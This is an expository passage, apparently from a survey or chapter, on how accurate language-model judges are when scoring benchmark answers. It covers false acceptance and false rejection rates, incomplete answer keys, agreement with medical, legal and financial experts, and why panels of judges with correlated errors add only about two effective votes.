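If a judge may accept answers outside the key, an evaluator needs to know how often it accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects valid ones. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measure both in *Chronologic*. Their benchmark has 866 questions that ask a model to answer as someone might have at a particular time between 1831 and 1930. The correct answers come almost entirely from texts of the period, and each question also has three to seven wrong or weaker options.

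For 520 of the questions, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares a model's reply with an answer from the historical source, without labels showing which is which. It picks the more accurate and relevant one or declares a tie, and the reply passes if it wins or ties. A valid reply can therefore pass even if it differs from the stored answer, which the strict prompt in the Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark does not allow.

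To estimate false acceptance, the researchers replaced the model's reply with an option they knew was wrong. For example, one question asks what title Philip V held before he became king of Spain. The answer is Duke of Anjou, and the wrong options include "Prince of Castille" and "the Duke of Orange". A false acceptance occurs when the judge prefers the wrong option or calls a tie. The researchers showed the judge every pair in both orders, so a question with one correct answer and four wrong options gives eight trials.

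Underwood and colleagues left out options that failed only on style. For example, a question from an 1895 engineering textbook asks for the force needed to move part of a lathe. The stored answer is 13.36 lbs. One of the options marked wrong is "13.4 lbf", which a judge could correctly accept on the physics because it is the same force, rounded and written with a modern abbreviation.

If the judge failed more than 25% of the trials on a question, the team moved that question to another scoring method. In the eight-trial example, this would take three failures. The false acceptance rate over all trials on the remaining 520 questions was 0.027.

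This figure is probably somewhat too low, because the researchers used the same trials to remove the worst questions and to calculate the rate for the rest. Some questions will have stayed because the judge did well on them by chance. A fresh set of wrong options would give a fairer estimate.

The rate also depends on how plausible the wrong options are. On the harder questions that use the other scoring method, the judge preferred the wrong option to the tested model's reply 35% of the time when a language model had written that option, and 20% of the time when it was a passage from another historical source. Mistakes in real replies may be more plausible than a made-up title for Philip V, so the judge may accept more of them.

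False rejection is harder to estimate because it requires answers that are known to be valid but differ from the stored one. The researchers had such answers for the 72 questions, out of 520, that have more than one answer from historical sources. They showed the judge two correct answers, again in both orders. The right verdict is a tie, so any preference is an error.

They then halved the error rate, because a mistaken preference causes a false rejection in only one of two cases. Suppose answers A and B are both valid and the judge prefers A. The model's reply fails if it is B and the stored answer is A, but passes if it is A and the stored answer is B. Halving gives a false rejection rate of 0.042, which means that the judge expressed a preference in about 8.4% of the trials.

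The judge's 4.2% rate of wrongly rejecting valid answers may not apply to all 520 questions. At that rate, a perfect model would score about 95.8%, but Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2% on the knowledge and inference questions (95% confidence interval 96.6% to 99.6%). The judge must therefore reject valid answers less often on those questions, which often have a single right answer. It probably does so more often on questions with several right answers, and an average over a mixed benchmark would hide the difference.

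### Questions that one comparison can't score

The other 346 questions include all 273 tasks that ask a model to write a passage or a line of dialogue for a given setting. Validity is a matter of degree on most of these, since a passage can be more or less believable as the work of, say, an American army engineer in 1861.

For these questions, Underwood and colleagues compare every correct answer and wrong option with every other. The judge, here Claude Sonnet 5, must choose a winner each time, using a list of reasons for which an answer to that question might deserve rejection. The researchers then fit a Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings. Each answer gets a strength θ, and the probability that answer *i* beats answer *j* is:

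*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The question for the army engineer is whether rifled guns would replace large smooth-bore guns in coastal forts. Two passages from the historical source count as correct, with strengths of 4.33 and 1.40. Human editors rated an imitation by Claude Opus 5 as half right, and it has a strength of 1.34. The formula gives the weaker historical passage about a 5% chance of beating the stronger one, and the imitation a 49% chance of beating the weaker passage. A single forced comparison could therefore easily reject a valid answer or pass a half-right one, depending on which passage it used.

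To score a new reply, the judge compares it with all the reference answers, in both orders. The researchers estimate its strength, subtract the average strength of the correct answers and convert the result to a score between 0 and 1. They set the scale so that an answer as strong as the average correct one gets 0.9. A GPT-4o reply to the question about guns beat the two weakest wrong options, lost to a stronger wrong option and to the Claude Opus 5 imitation, and scored 0.159.

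Six people then judged 90 pairs of model replies, with two people for each pair. They agreed with each other 66.7% of the time and with the automatic ranking 68.9%. The researchers had deliberately included many close pairs, which lowers both figures. On this task, the automatic ranking seems to match a human reader about as well as another human does. But the ranking only shows which of two replies fits better, not whether either is acceptable.

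### Matching one stored answer

Judges can do much better when each question has only one answer. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,064 questions about local culture in 11 language groups. Every question must have exactly one short, factual answer that doesn't change over time. Native speakers wrote the questions, a language model checked that each answer was unique, and inspectors sent back questions with problems.

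The judge, Gemini-3.1-Pro, decides whether a reply contains the stored answer. Its prompt allows aliases, translated names and different spellings if they clearly refer to the same thing, so it allows more variation than the prompt in the Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark. The judge still rejects any reply that gives a different answer.

Chen and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 600 replies, 200 from each of three models. The verdicts matched the labels on all but 12 replies (98%). Agreement in the nine languages tested ranged from 64 of 67 replies in Malay to all 66 in Thai, too small a difference to show that the judge is worse at Malay. The judge was also one of the three models, but its verdicts matched the human labels about as often on its own replies (98.0%) as on those of the other two (98.5% and 97.5%).

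The 98% agreement isn't a product of an uneven sample, unlike the 90% agreement in the earlier example of a judge that accepts everything. On the full benchmark, the three models answered correctly about 55% of the time on average. If the sample had a similar mix of correct and incorrect answers, 98% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.96.

However, the human annotators and the judge were both asked whether the reply contained the stored answer. If the key omitted a valid answer, both would mark that answer wrong, and the study would count this as agreement. This risk is small for MSQA because its designers worked hard to exclude questions with several answers. On multi-answer questions with incomplete keys, a judge could agree with annotators 98% of the time under these instructions and still reject many valid replies.

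Annotators can detect that problem only if they judge the reply itself without being limited to the key, as in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues. Underwood and colleagues partly address it by testing the judge on pairs of valid answers, but only with answers they had already found.

### When many models give the same answer

A popular answer that isn't in the key may be valid, or it may be a mistake that several models share. In the six-model example, suppose the key is complete and the three strongest models have learned the same misconception. All three still score 0 on the question, the two weaker models still score 1, and the correlation is still −0.41, so the statistic can't distinguish a missing synonym from a shared mistake.

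An evaluator therefore shouldn't add an answer to the key just because many models give it. If the answer is wrong, every model that gives it will be marked correct, and the models that avoided the mistake will lose their advantage. Someone has to check the answer against a source that doesn't depend on the models.

A sound question can also look suspicious because it requires a different skill from the rest of the benchmark. Truong and colleagues show that when a benchmark measures several skills, the covariance between questions *j* and *k* has approximately the same sign as λⱼᵀΣλₖ. λⱼ and λₖ describe how much each question depends on each skill, and Σ describes how the skills vary together across models. The covariance can be negative if models that are good at one skill tend to be bad at another, even when both answer keys are correct.

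The opposite failure occurs when all the models agree. If all six give the same valid answer and the key omits it, they all score 0. Because their scores don't vary, the item-total correlation is undefined and can't reveal the error in the key. The same happens if the key contains only a wrong answer and every model gives it, since they all score 1.

Before the expert review, Lelièvre and colleagues ran ten models on the candidate questions. They kept any question that no model got right and marked it for an expert to examine, which should catch a key that lacks the answer all the models give. They dropped the questions that all ten got right, which were 85 of the 307 Kiswahili candidates and 217 of the 377 English ones. Some of these could have had wrong keys that matched a mistake all the models made. Dropping them keeps such errors out of the benchmark, but nobody finds out that the keys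 were wrong.

The rule may have raised the share of questions with incomplete keys. It is unlikely that all ten models will be marked correct on a question whose key omits a common valid answer, so such a question usually stays in the set while many sound ones are dropped. The team also favoured questions that separated strong models from weak ones, which probably removed some of the faulty questions.

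Between these extremes, the statistics work better with more varied models. Truong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often have results from fewer than 100 models, many with similar training data and designs, which can hide faults. On GSM8K, the share of faulty questions among the 50 most suspicious rose as the researchers included models from more organisations. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, and the researchers didn't measure how many false alarms this caused.

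Score patterns are most useful for finding valid answers that many models give but the key omits. They will not reveal a valid answer that hardly any model gives, even if the group of models is large and varied. If one model in 90 answers "Jicheng" to the question about Beijing's former names, its score of 0 barely changes the statistics, and the key stays as it is. Benchmarks for document retrieval have a similar gap when nobody has labelled a relevant document. To catch valid answers that few models give, a judge or a person has to check whether each reply outside the key is valid.

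## Model verdicts against specialists in medicine, law and finance

Checking a reply that isn't in the answer key takes knowledge of the subject. Several studies in medicine, law and finance have tested whether model judges know enough by comparing their verdicts with those of specialists. Specialists also make mistakes and disagree with each other, so these comparisons need to measure how often two specialists agree.

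### Exam questions without their options

A multiple-choice question with one correct option may have many correct answers once the options are removed. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* when they made exam questions open-ended. Some questions asked which statement was incorrect. Without a list to choose from, the models made up their own false statements, which answered the question as worded but didn't match the answer key.

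The researchers therefore needed a judge that could also assess answers outside the key. They chose DeepSeek-V4-Pro and tested it on four smaller models' answers to questions from two exams, one for medical graduates and one for specialists. Six medical experts each received 200 answers, with the questions and official answers, and marked each answer correct or incorrect. Fifteen of each expert's 200 answers were control items that all six experts judged.

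The experts discarded 167 of the 1,200 items because the question was unclear or invalid. Another 16 labels were missing. The researchers dropped one expert whose verdicts on the control items differed from the others'. Without the control items, 743 answers remained, each with a verdict from one expert. The kappa between the judge and the experts was 0.649.

The paper gives only the totals for each side, but together with the kappa they are enough to work out the rest:

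| | Expert: correct | Expert: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 187 | 83 | 270 |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 33 | 440 | 473 |
| **Total** | 220 | 523 | 743 |

If the experts were always right, the judge accepted 16% of the invalid answers and rejected 15% of the valid ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.85.

The five remaining experts agreed with one another at a Fleiss' kappa of 0.921 (a version of kappa for more than two raters), compared with the judge's kappa of 0.649. The true gap is probably smaller, because the experts' figure comes from only 15 control items, and the researchers had used the same items to exclude the sixth expert.

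### What the judges and the experts missed

To find out why model judges and experts disagreed, a senior physician reviewed 74 answers on which one expert had contradicted the unanimous verdict of seven models. The models were from OpenAI and Anthropic and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The physician excluded three cases because the official answer was out of date, and checked the other 71 for six possible causes of disagreement, more than one of which could apply to the same answer.

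| Feature of the answer | Cases | Accepted by the expert | Accepted by all seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answer to another reading of the question | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Expected answer plus a faulty addition | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Medical term that doesn't exist | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Less specific than the official answer | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Real term with wrong spelling or notation | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Real term with the wrong meaning | 4 | 1 | 3 |

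The judges tended to look for the official answer. They passed replies that contained it, overlooking errors elsewhere, and usually failed replies that didn't, even valid ones. The false statements that models made up are an example of the second error. A majority vote wouldn't have corrected any of these cases, because all seven judges agreed. Lasik and colleagues suggest that more explicit instructions might help with some of them.

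The review gives less information about what the experts missed. They accepted two answers that contained invented terms, and they graded answers less specific than the key inconsistently. The physician didn't look for cases where an expert and the judges had all made the same mistake.

The excluded expert accounts for 28 of the 71 cases, including 13 of the 20 answers that were valid under another reading of the question. The expert accepted 12 of those 13. The published totals imply that this expert discarded at most one question, while the other five discarded about 33 each. The expert may have been careless, or may have judged ambiguous questions that the others threw out. Either way, the 743 answers probably cover relatively few questions with several valid readings, which the judges handled worst. Agreement could well be lower than 0.649 on a set that kept those questions.

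### A jury for hospital diagnoses

A diagnosis is harder to mark as right or wrong, so some studies score it instead. Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, tested a panel of three LLM judges on cases from South African public hospitals. They call the panel a jury, which helps distinguish it from the study's panels of doctors.

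For each of 300 patients, a pair of specialists (two internal medicine physicians or two paediatricians) agreed on a diagnosis. They then compared it with a language model's diagnosis and, in 30 cases, with the ward doctors' diagnosis too. They gave scores from 1 to 5 for the diagnosis, the clinical reasoning, the patient's safety under the resulting treatment, and the differential diagnosis (the conditions that could explain the patient's first symptoms).

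The jury consisted of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Each model scored the same diagnoses, using the specialists' own diagnosis and reasoning as the reference, and the researchers averaged the three scores. A second group of specialists scored 30 of the diagnoses using the same information the jury had.

| Compared with the first specialists | Diagnosis | Differential diagnosis | Reasoning | Safety |
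|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury, points lower on average | 0.89 | 1.30 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Second specialists, points lower on average | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Jury, rank correlation | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Second specialists, rank correlation | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The jury was about a point too strict, but its rank correlation with the first specialists, which measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the diagnoses, was higher than the second specialists' on all four scores. The second specialists' correlations are rough because they come from only 30 diagnoses. For the differential diagnosis, the 95% confidence interval for their correlation runs from about −0.25 to 0.49. On those same 30 diagnoses, the jury had the higher correlation in at least 76% of random resamples for every score.

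Both the jury and the second specialists agreed least with the first specialists on the differential diagnosis. This is the one of the four scores that most resembles a question with several valid answers, because two good doctors can list different possible diagnoses for the same symptoms.

A constant gap matters little if an evaluator only wants to rank models. The jury ranked eight sources of diagnoses in a similar order to the specialists, with a Kendall's τ of 0.78 (1 would be an identical order). But if an evaluator counts every diagnosis with a score of 4 or more as valid, a jury that scores a point too low will reject many valid ones.

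### Correcting the jury's strictness

Rouillard and colleagues corrected for the gap with isotonic regression, which finds the curve that best converts a judge's scores into the specialists' scores and never falls as the judge's score rises. They fitted a curve for each judge and type of score on four fifths of the diagnoses and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had used every diagnosis for testing.

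Calibration removed the average gap. For the main diagnosis score, the typical error (root mean squared error) fell from 1.4 points to 1.0, and a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones rose from 0.44 to 0.54. The rank correlation hardly changed, because the calibration curve can't reverse the order of two scores from the same judge. Calibration can therefore correct a judge that is too strict, but not one that scores worse answers above better ones.

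The curves also have to come from the same kind of task. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 was stricter than physicians on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, giving an average score of 71% where physicians gave 88%. On emergency department cases it was more lenient, giving 82% where physicians gave 78%. A correction fitted to the first set would make Claude's scores on the second even less accurate.

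### Dangerous diagnoses

Because an average can hide a few serious mistakes, Rouillard and colleagues looked at diagnoses that the first specialists considered dangerous, with a safety score of 1 or 2. They counted a severe error whenever another rater's safety score was at least three points higher. The jury made this error in 4.2% of cases and the second specialists in 16.7%. They estimated a probability of about 96% that the jury's true rate is lower than the second specialists'.

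Two problems weaken the comparison. The second specialists had seen only two of the nine diagnoses on which anyone made a severe error, so their 16.7% rate comes from one or two mistakes. The jury's strictness also gives it an advantage, because a rater who scores a point lower on average is less likely to score anything three points too high. The rates use the jury's uncalibrated scores.

Some of the jury's severe errors may not be errors. In one case, the specialists thought a diagnosis was dangerous because it left out tuberculosis, but the diagnosis did include it. In another, the specialists knew that a stroke patient was young, which affects treatment, while the jury didn't have the patient's age.

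The jury also helped choose cases for specialists to review. It scored diagnoses from language models against those of the ward doctors, and the researchers sent the specialists many of the cases with low safety scores. The lower the score, the more likely the specialists were to disagree with the ward diagnosis. They disagreed in 137 of the 300 cases, although this share would have been smaller in a random sample.

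### How often specialists agree with each other

The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that model judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. Whether 83% is good depends on how often two experts would agree on the same items.

In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,100 tasks in law and finance, the experts' agreement was no higher than the judges'. Professionals wrote each task and a list of 10 to 30 criteria for marking it. A criterion might be that the reply discusses a particular section of the US tax code, with points deducted if that section is irrelevant. For 101 tasks, two experts and three judges then decided which criteria the replies from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met.

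| Rater | Average kappa with the experts | Average macro F1 with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

The two best judges perform about as well as the experts. They score slightly higher on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1, which is the average of the F1 for criteria marked as met and the F1 for those marked as not met. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini as their judge because it was cheaper.

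Being level with the experts is still some way from being perfect. Suppose that half of the criteria are met and that all raters make mistakes at random, with each expert wrong in a fraction *e* of cases and the judge wrong in a fraction *j*. Then:

κ(expert, expert) = (1 − 2*e*)²

κ(judge, expert) = (1 − 2*j*)(1 − 2*e*)

A kappa of 0.589 between experts means that each is wrong about 12% of the time. A judge that never made a mistake would have a kappa of only 0.77 with them, because it would disagree whenever they were wrong. GPT-4.1's kappa of 0.605 implies an error rate of about 11%, so the model would be about as accurate as one expert.

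This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent, which they probably aren't. A judge and an expert can misread a vaguely worded criterion in the same way, and shared mistakes raise agreement without making either more accurate. The criteria may also leave out a sound legal argument, which has the same effect as an incomplete answer key.

### Agreement depends on the task

Buckley and colleagues made the same comparison for five sets of clinical cases, using the newer models Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 as judges.

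| Cases | Physicians with each other | Best judge with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| *NEJM* Healer | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* case reports | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Grey Matters management cases | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

The best judge matched the physicians on three sets, but no single judge did so on all five. The table also overstates the judges' performance because the best one was picked after the results were known. On the landmark cases, which use a 19-point scale, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude and GPT-5 and 44% for the three combined. An evaluator who chose a judge without checking it against physicians could have got much lower agreement than the table shows.

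Training on a few expert scores can make a model agree much more closely with experts. Buckley and colleagues trained a much smaller model on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. On three of the five sets, it then agreed with physicians at least as well as they agreed with each other, including on the case reports, where its agreement reached 92%. On the landmark cases, training on 93 scored responses to two cases raised its agreement from 46% to 61%.

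Agreement can also depend on which aspect of an answer is judged. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 to each of 100 questions from real patients. Six physicians assessed the answers, three per answer, on whether they were correct, were relevant and explained the risks. Each physician rated some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence.

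When the physicians rated whole answers, their agreement was 0.74 on correctness and 0.71 on relevance, but only 0.24 on risks. Rating individual sentences instead raised agreement on correctness to about 0.9 and lowered agreement on relevance to about 0.3. This makes sense because a reader can check a fact in one sentence but needs the whole answer to see whether it addresses the question. Risks are hard to rate either way because the physicians have to decide what the answer should have mentioned.

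Given nearly the same instructions as the physicians, GPT-4o agreed with them on correctness and relevance about as well as they agreed with each other, and sometimes better. But the paper uses Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories. The judge in the earlier example, which accepts every answer when 90% are valid, would score 0.80 on this measure. The physicians rated nearly all the answers from GPT-4 and Llama as correct, so high agreement on correctness doesn't show that GPT-4o can identify the wrong ones.

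Rouillard and colleagues cite a study of clinical support in Rwanda in which the best model judges matched experts on only 4 of 11 criteria. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, concludes that evaluators should check a judge against physicians separately for each criterion.

### Questions the judge can't answer

Judges may also agree with experts on easy questions and fail on hard ones. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this with 200 questions. Finance professionals wrote 160 of them, with reference answers, and the other 40 were maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered every question, and three annotators marked each answer. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

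Five of the models then served as judges, with and without the expert-written reference answers. Krumdick and colleagues separated the questions that each judge had itself answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The table shows the kappa between each judge and the experts:

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Answered correctly: expert reference | Answered incorrectly: no reference | Answered incorrectly: expert reference |
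|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, every judge did little better than chance on the questions it had got wrong. Providing a correct reference fixed most of this problem. It also helped on questions the judge could answer, and small judges with references often did better than large ones without. Letting a judge write its own reference didn't solve the problem, since a model that gets a question wrong will write a wrong reference.

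All five judges date from 2024. Newer models can answer more of these questions, so they should be better at judging this set. But evaluators usually test new models on questions that current models often get wrong, and an unaided judge is likely to be weakest on those questions.

Judges need a correct reference answer. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the average kappa across the five judges was 0.69 with an expert's reference and 0.61 with one that GPT-4o had written and people had verified. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a reference that an expert had edited to make it subtly wrong. A reference from another question did no harm. Checking a model's draft seems nearly as good as writing a reference from scratch, but skipping the check is risky, because the researchers found that 15 of the 40 references GPT-4 had written for the existing benchmark were wrong or had faulty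 reasoning.

Krumdick and colleagues designed the finance questions to have only one correct answer, so their results show how well references work in the easiest case. The results with subtly wrong references hint at what happens in harder cases. These references mainly caused judges to reject correct answers that differed from them, although a judge occasionally detected the error and overruled the reference. The unanimous rejections of valid answers in the Polish study fit this pattern.

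### When the experts are wrong

The comparisons so far have counted a disagreement with the experts as the judge's mistake. Cecil and Freedman (2026) tested that assumption in *Beyond Majority Vote*, using long chatbot replies to medical questions, mostly about cystic fibrosis and infectious diseases in children. They labelled sections of replies as containing an error or not. This task differs from scoring short answers, but it also raises the question of whether the judge is wrong when it disagrees with the experts.

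Medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers read the replies first, and GPT-5 then looked for errors in the same sections. Cecil and Freedman sent 834 sections to two kinds of adjudicators: medical experts, who relied on their training, and fact-checkers, who looked for published evidence. The readers had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5 on nearly all of these sections.

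| | Errors found, according to medical experts | Errors found, according to fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| One first reader | 21% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 80% |

The first readers missed about 80% of the errors, and all three groups of readers did badly. GPT-5 found far more, and the adjudicators confirmed 90% of the errors it reported. But it still missed 20% to 30% of the errors, including some that the readers had caught.

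Something similar seems to have happened in MedExpert, an older dataset in which medical experts had marked errors in chatbot replies. New adjudicators confirmed an error in 78% of the sections that GPT-5 had flagged and the original experts hadn't. Some of these errors were minor or not really medical, so the original experts may have left them unmarked on purpose.

The adjudicators were also an imperfect standard. Two medical experts who saw the same section agreed in 92 of 114 cases (81%), and in 90 of those 92 both reported an error. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was only 0.05, because nearly every verdict was "error". The sample contained too few error-free sections to show whether the experts could recognise one.

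GPT-5 agreed more with both the fact-checkers and the medical experts than these two groups of adjudicators agreed with each other. On a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, agreement was 0.40 between GPT-5 and the fact-checkers, 0.23 between GPT-5 and the medical experts, and 0.18 between the two groups. However, the adjudicators read GPT-5's comments before they decided, which may have swayed some of them. In 12% of their initial judgments, the medical experts said they would need to do more research.

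### What agreement with a fallible expert can show

Cecil and Freedman also scored GPT-5 against only the sections on which all the first readers had agreed. By that standard, 2% of the errors it reported were real, compared with 90% after adjudication. Most of its apparent false alarms were errors that the readers had missed.

A low kappa between a judge and an expert shows that at least one of them is often wrong, but not which one. More verdicts from similar experts may not settle the question, because the experts can share a bias. Bologna and colleagues found that physicians gave answers written by other physicians an average of 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when they rated whole answers, but 0.99 when they rated individual sentences. The researchers suspect that physicians rating whole answers marked them down for being short. If they are right, a judge trained to copy the whole-answer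 ratings would learn to prefer longer answers, and its agreement with physicians would rise.

High agreement with experts is useful evidence of a judge's accuracy if the judge and the experts tend to make different mistakes. In that case, a judge that agrees with experts as often as the experts agree with each other is probably about as accurate as one of them. But agreement can't reveal a mistake they share, such as one caused by an incomplete answer key.

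Reviewing the disagreements, as Cecil and Freedman did, shows which side was right in each case but doesn't find errors that both sides missed. In 35 of their 834 sections, neither the readers nor GPT-5 flagged anything, even though the prompt was designed to introduce an error. The researchers knew to check those sections only because they had written the prompts. The adjudicators saw hardly any other sections that both sides had passed, so GPT-5's true detection rate is probably below 71%. To estimate it, adjudicators would have to check a random sample of the sections on which the readers and GPT-5 agreed.

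## Nine judges, about two effective votes: what a panel adds

A panel of judges adds less the more often its members are wrong about the same items.

If judges err independently, a panel is much more accurate than a single judge. Suppose three judges are each right 90% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. All three are wrong on 0.1% of items. An evaluator who sent every split vote to perfect reviewers would therefore send them 27% of items, and only that 0.1% would still be scored wrongly.

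With nine such judges, the majority would be right 99.9% of the time. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785. It states that if voters choose between two options independently and each is right more often than not, the accuracy of the majority approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

### The first panels

Scoring with a panel largely goes back to Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024). *Replacing Judges with Juries* compared GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each judge was given a question, a reference answer and a reply, and the panel decided by majority vote whether the reply was correct. The table shows agreement with human verdicts, measured by kappa, on three sets of questions.

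| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost less than a seventh as much. But its lead over its own best member was only 0.014 on Natural Questions and 0.004 on TriviaQA, and Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel on HotpotQA. Most of the improvement over GPT-4 came from using judges that were better at this task rather than from the vote.

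Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 did badly because it was drawing on background knowledge instead of comparing the reply with the reference. A prompt telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725. The human annotators had decided only whether the reply contained the reference answer, so a judge that correctly accepted "Jicheng" when the reference was "Peking" would be counted as wrong.

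The panel also helps when evaluators rank models. Judge models tend to favour their own answers, and mixing judges from different companies reduces this bias. On HotpotQA, the gap between automatic and human scores varied less from model to model with the panel (a standard deviation of 2.2 points) than with GPT-3.5 alone (6.1 points).

### Nine judges on the same sentence pairs

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far a larger panel falls short of independence. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They labelled sentence pairs rather than answers, deciding whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

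The main test used 1,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset, each labeled by 100 people. Kohli counted the most common human label as correct. He then calculated the correlation between the two judges' errors for each of the 36 possible pairs of judges. The correlation is 1 if two judges are wrong on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The average was 0.391.

The effective number of votes follows from how correlation affects an average. If *k* votes each have variance σ² and are independent, their average has variance σ²/*k*. If every two votes have correlation φ, the variance is larger:

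Variance of the average = (σ²/*k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Independent votes numbering *n* would have the same variance if σ²/*n* equals this expression, which gives:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

For this panel, *n* = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would hardly help, because *n* cannot exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. Panels of five drawn from the nine already averaged 1.96 effective votes.

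The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%. To estimate how well independent judges would have done, Kohli measured how often each judge confused each label with every other label, separately for pairs with low, medium and high human disagreement. He then used these rates to simulate each judge's votes independently. The simulated majority was right 94.0% of the time, 22 points more than the real one. Because the simulation used separate error rates for each level of disagreement, differences in difficulty between the three levels can't explain the gap. Using ten levels instead of three accounted for only 13.5% of it.

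Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two replies to a prompt.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

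On three of the four datasets, the best judge was clearly more accurate than the panel. This comparison is a little unfair to panels, because an evaluator needs human labels to find out which judge is best, and the best judge on MNLI wasn't the best on SNLI. On MNLI, the panel scored 4.5 points above the nine judges' average accuracy of 67.5%, which is the accuracy to expect from a judge picked at random. A panel thus helps protect against choosing a weak judge. If an evaluator has enough human labels to compare the judges, using the best one alone may be cheaper and more accurate.

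A small clinical comparison also suggests that a panel adds little over its best judge. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges rated replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The majority vote's kappa with the human consensus was 0.74, compared with 0.75 for the best single judge and 0.68 and 0.56 for the other two.

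Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. Two judges from the same family had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Rewording the prompt made no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

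### What correlation does to a vote

The effective number of votes describes the variance of an average, so it doesn't say directly how often the majority will be right. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested a formula that does. It assumes that each item has its own probability *q* that any given judge is right about it. The judges err independently given *q*, but *q* varies from item to item according to a beta distribution with parameters:

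α = *p*(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − *p*)(1/ρ − 1)

Here *p* is the average accuracy of a judge and ρ is the correlation between judges' errors. The probability that three judges are all wrong is then:

β(β + 1)(β + 2) / [(α + β)(α + β + 1)(α + β + 2)]

The researchers applied the formula to panels made by sampling one model several times. On 419 difficult comparisons, the usual calculation, which assumes independent judges, differed from the panels' real accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the corrected formula. Votes from the same model were highly correlated, with correlations of up to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models. A panel of five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single vote.

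The same formula can be applied to the opening example of three judges who are each right 90% of the time, now with the correlation that Kohli found:

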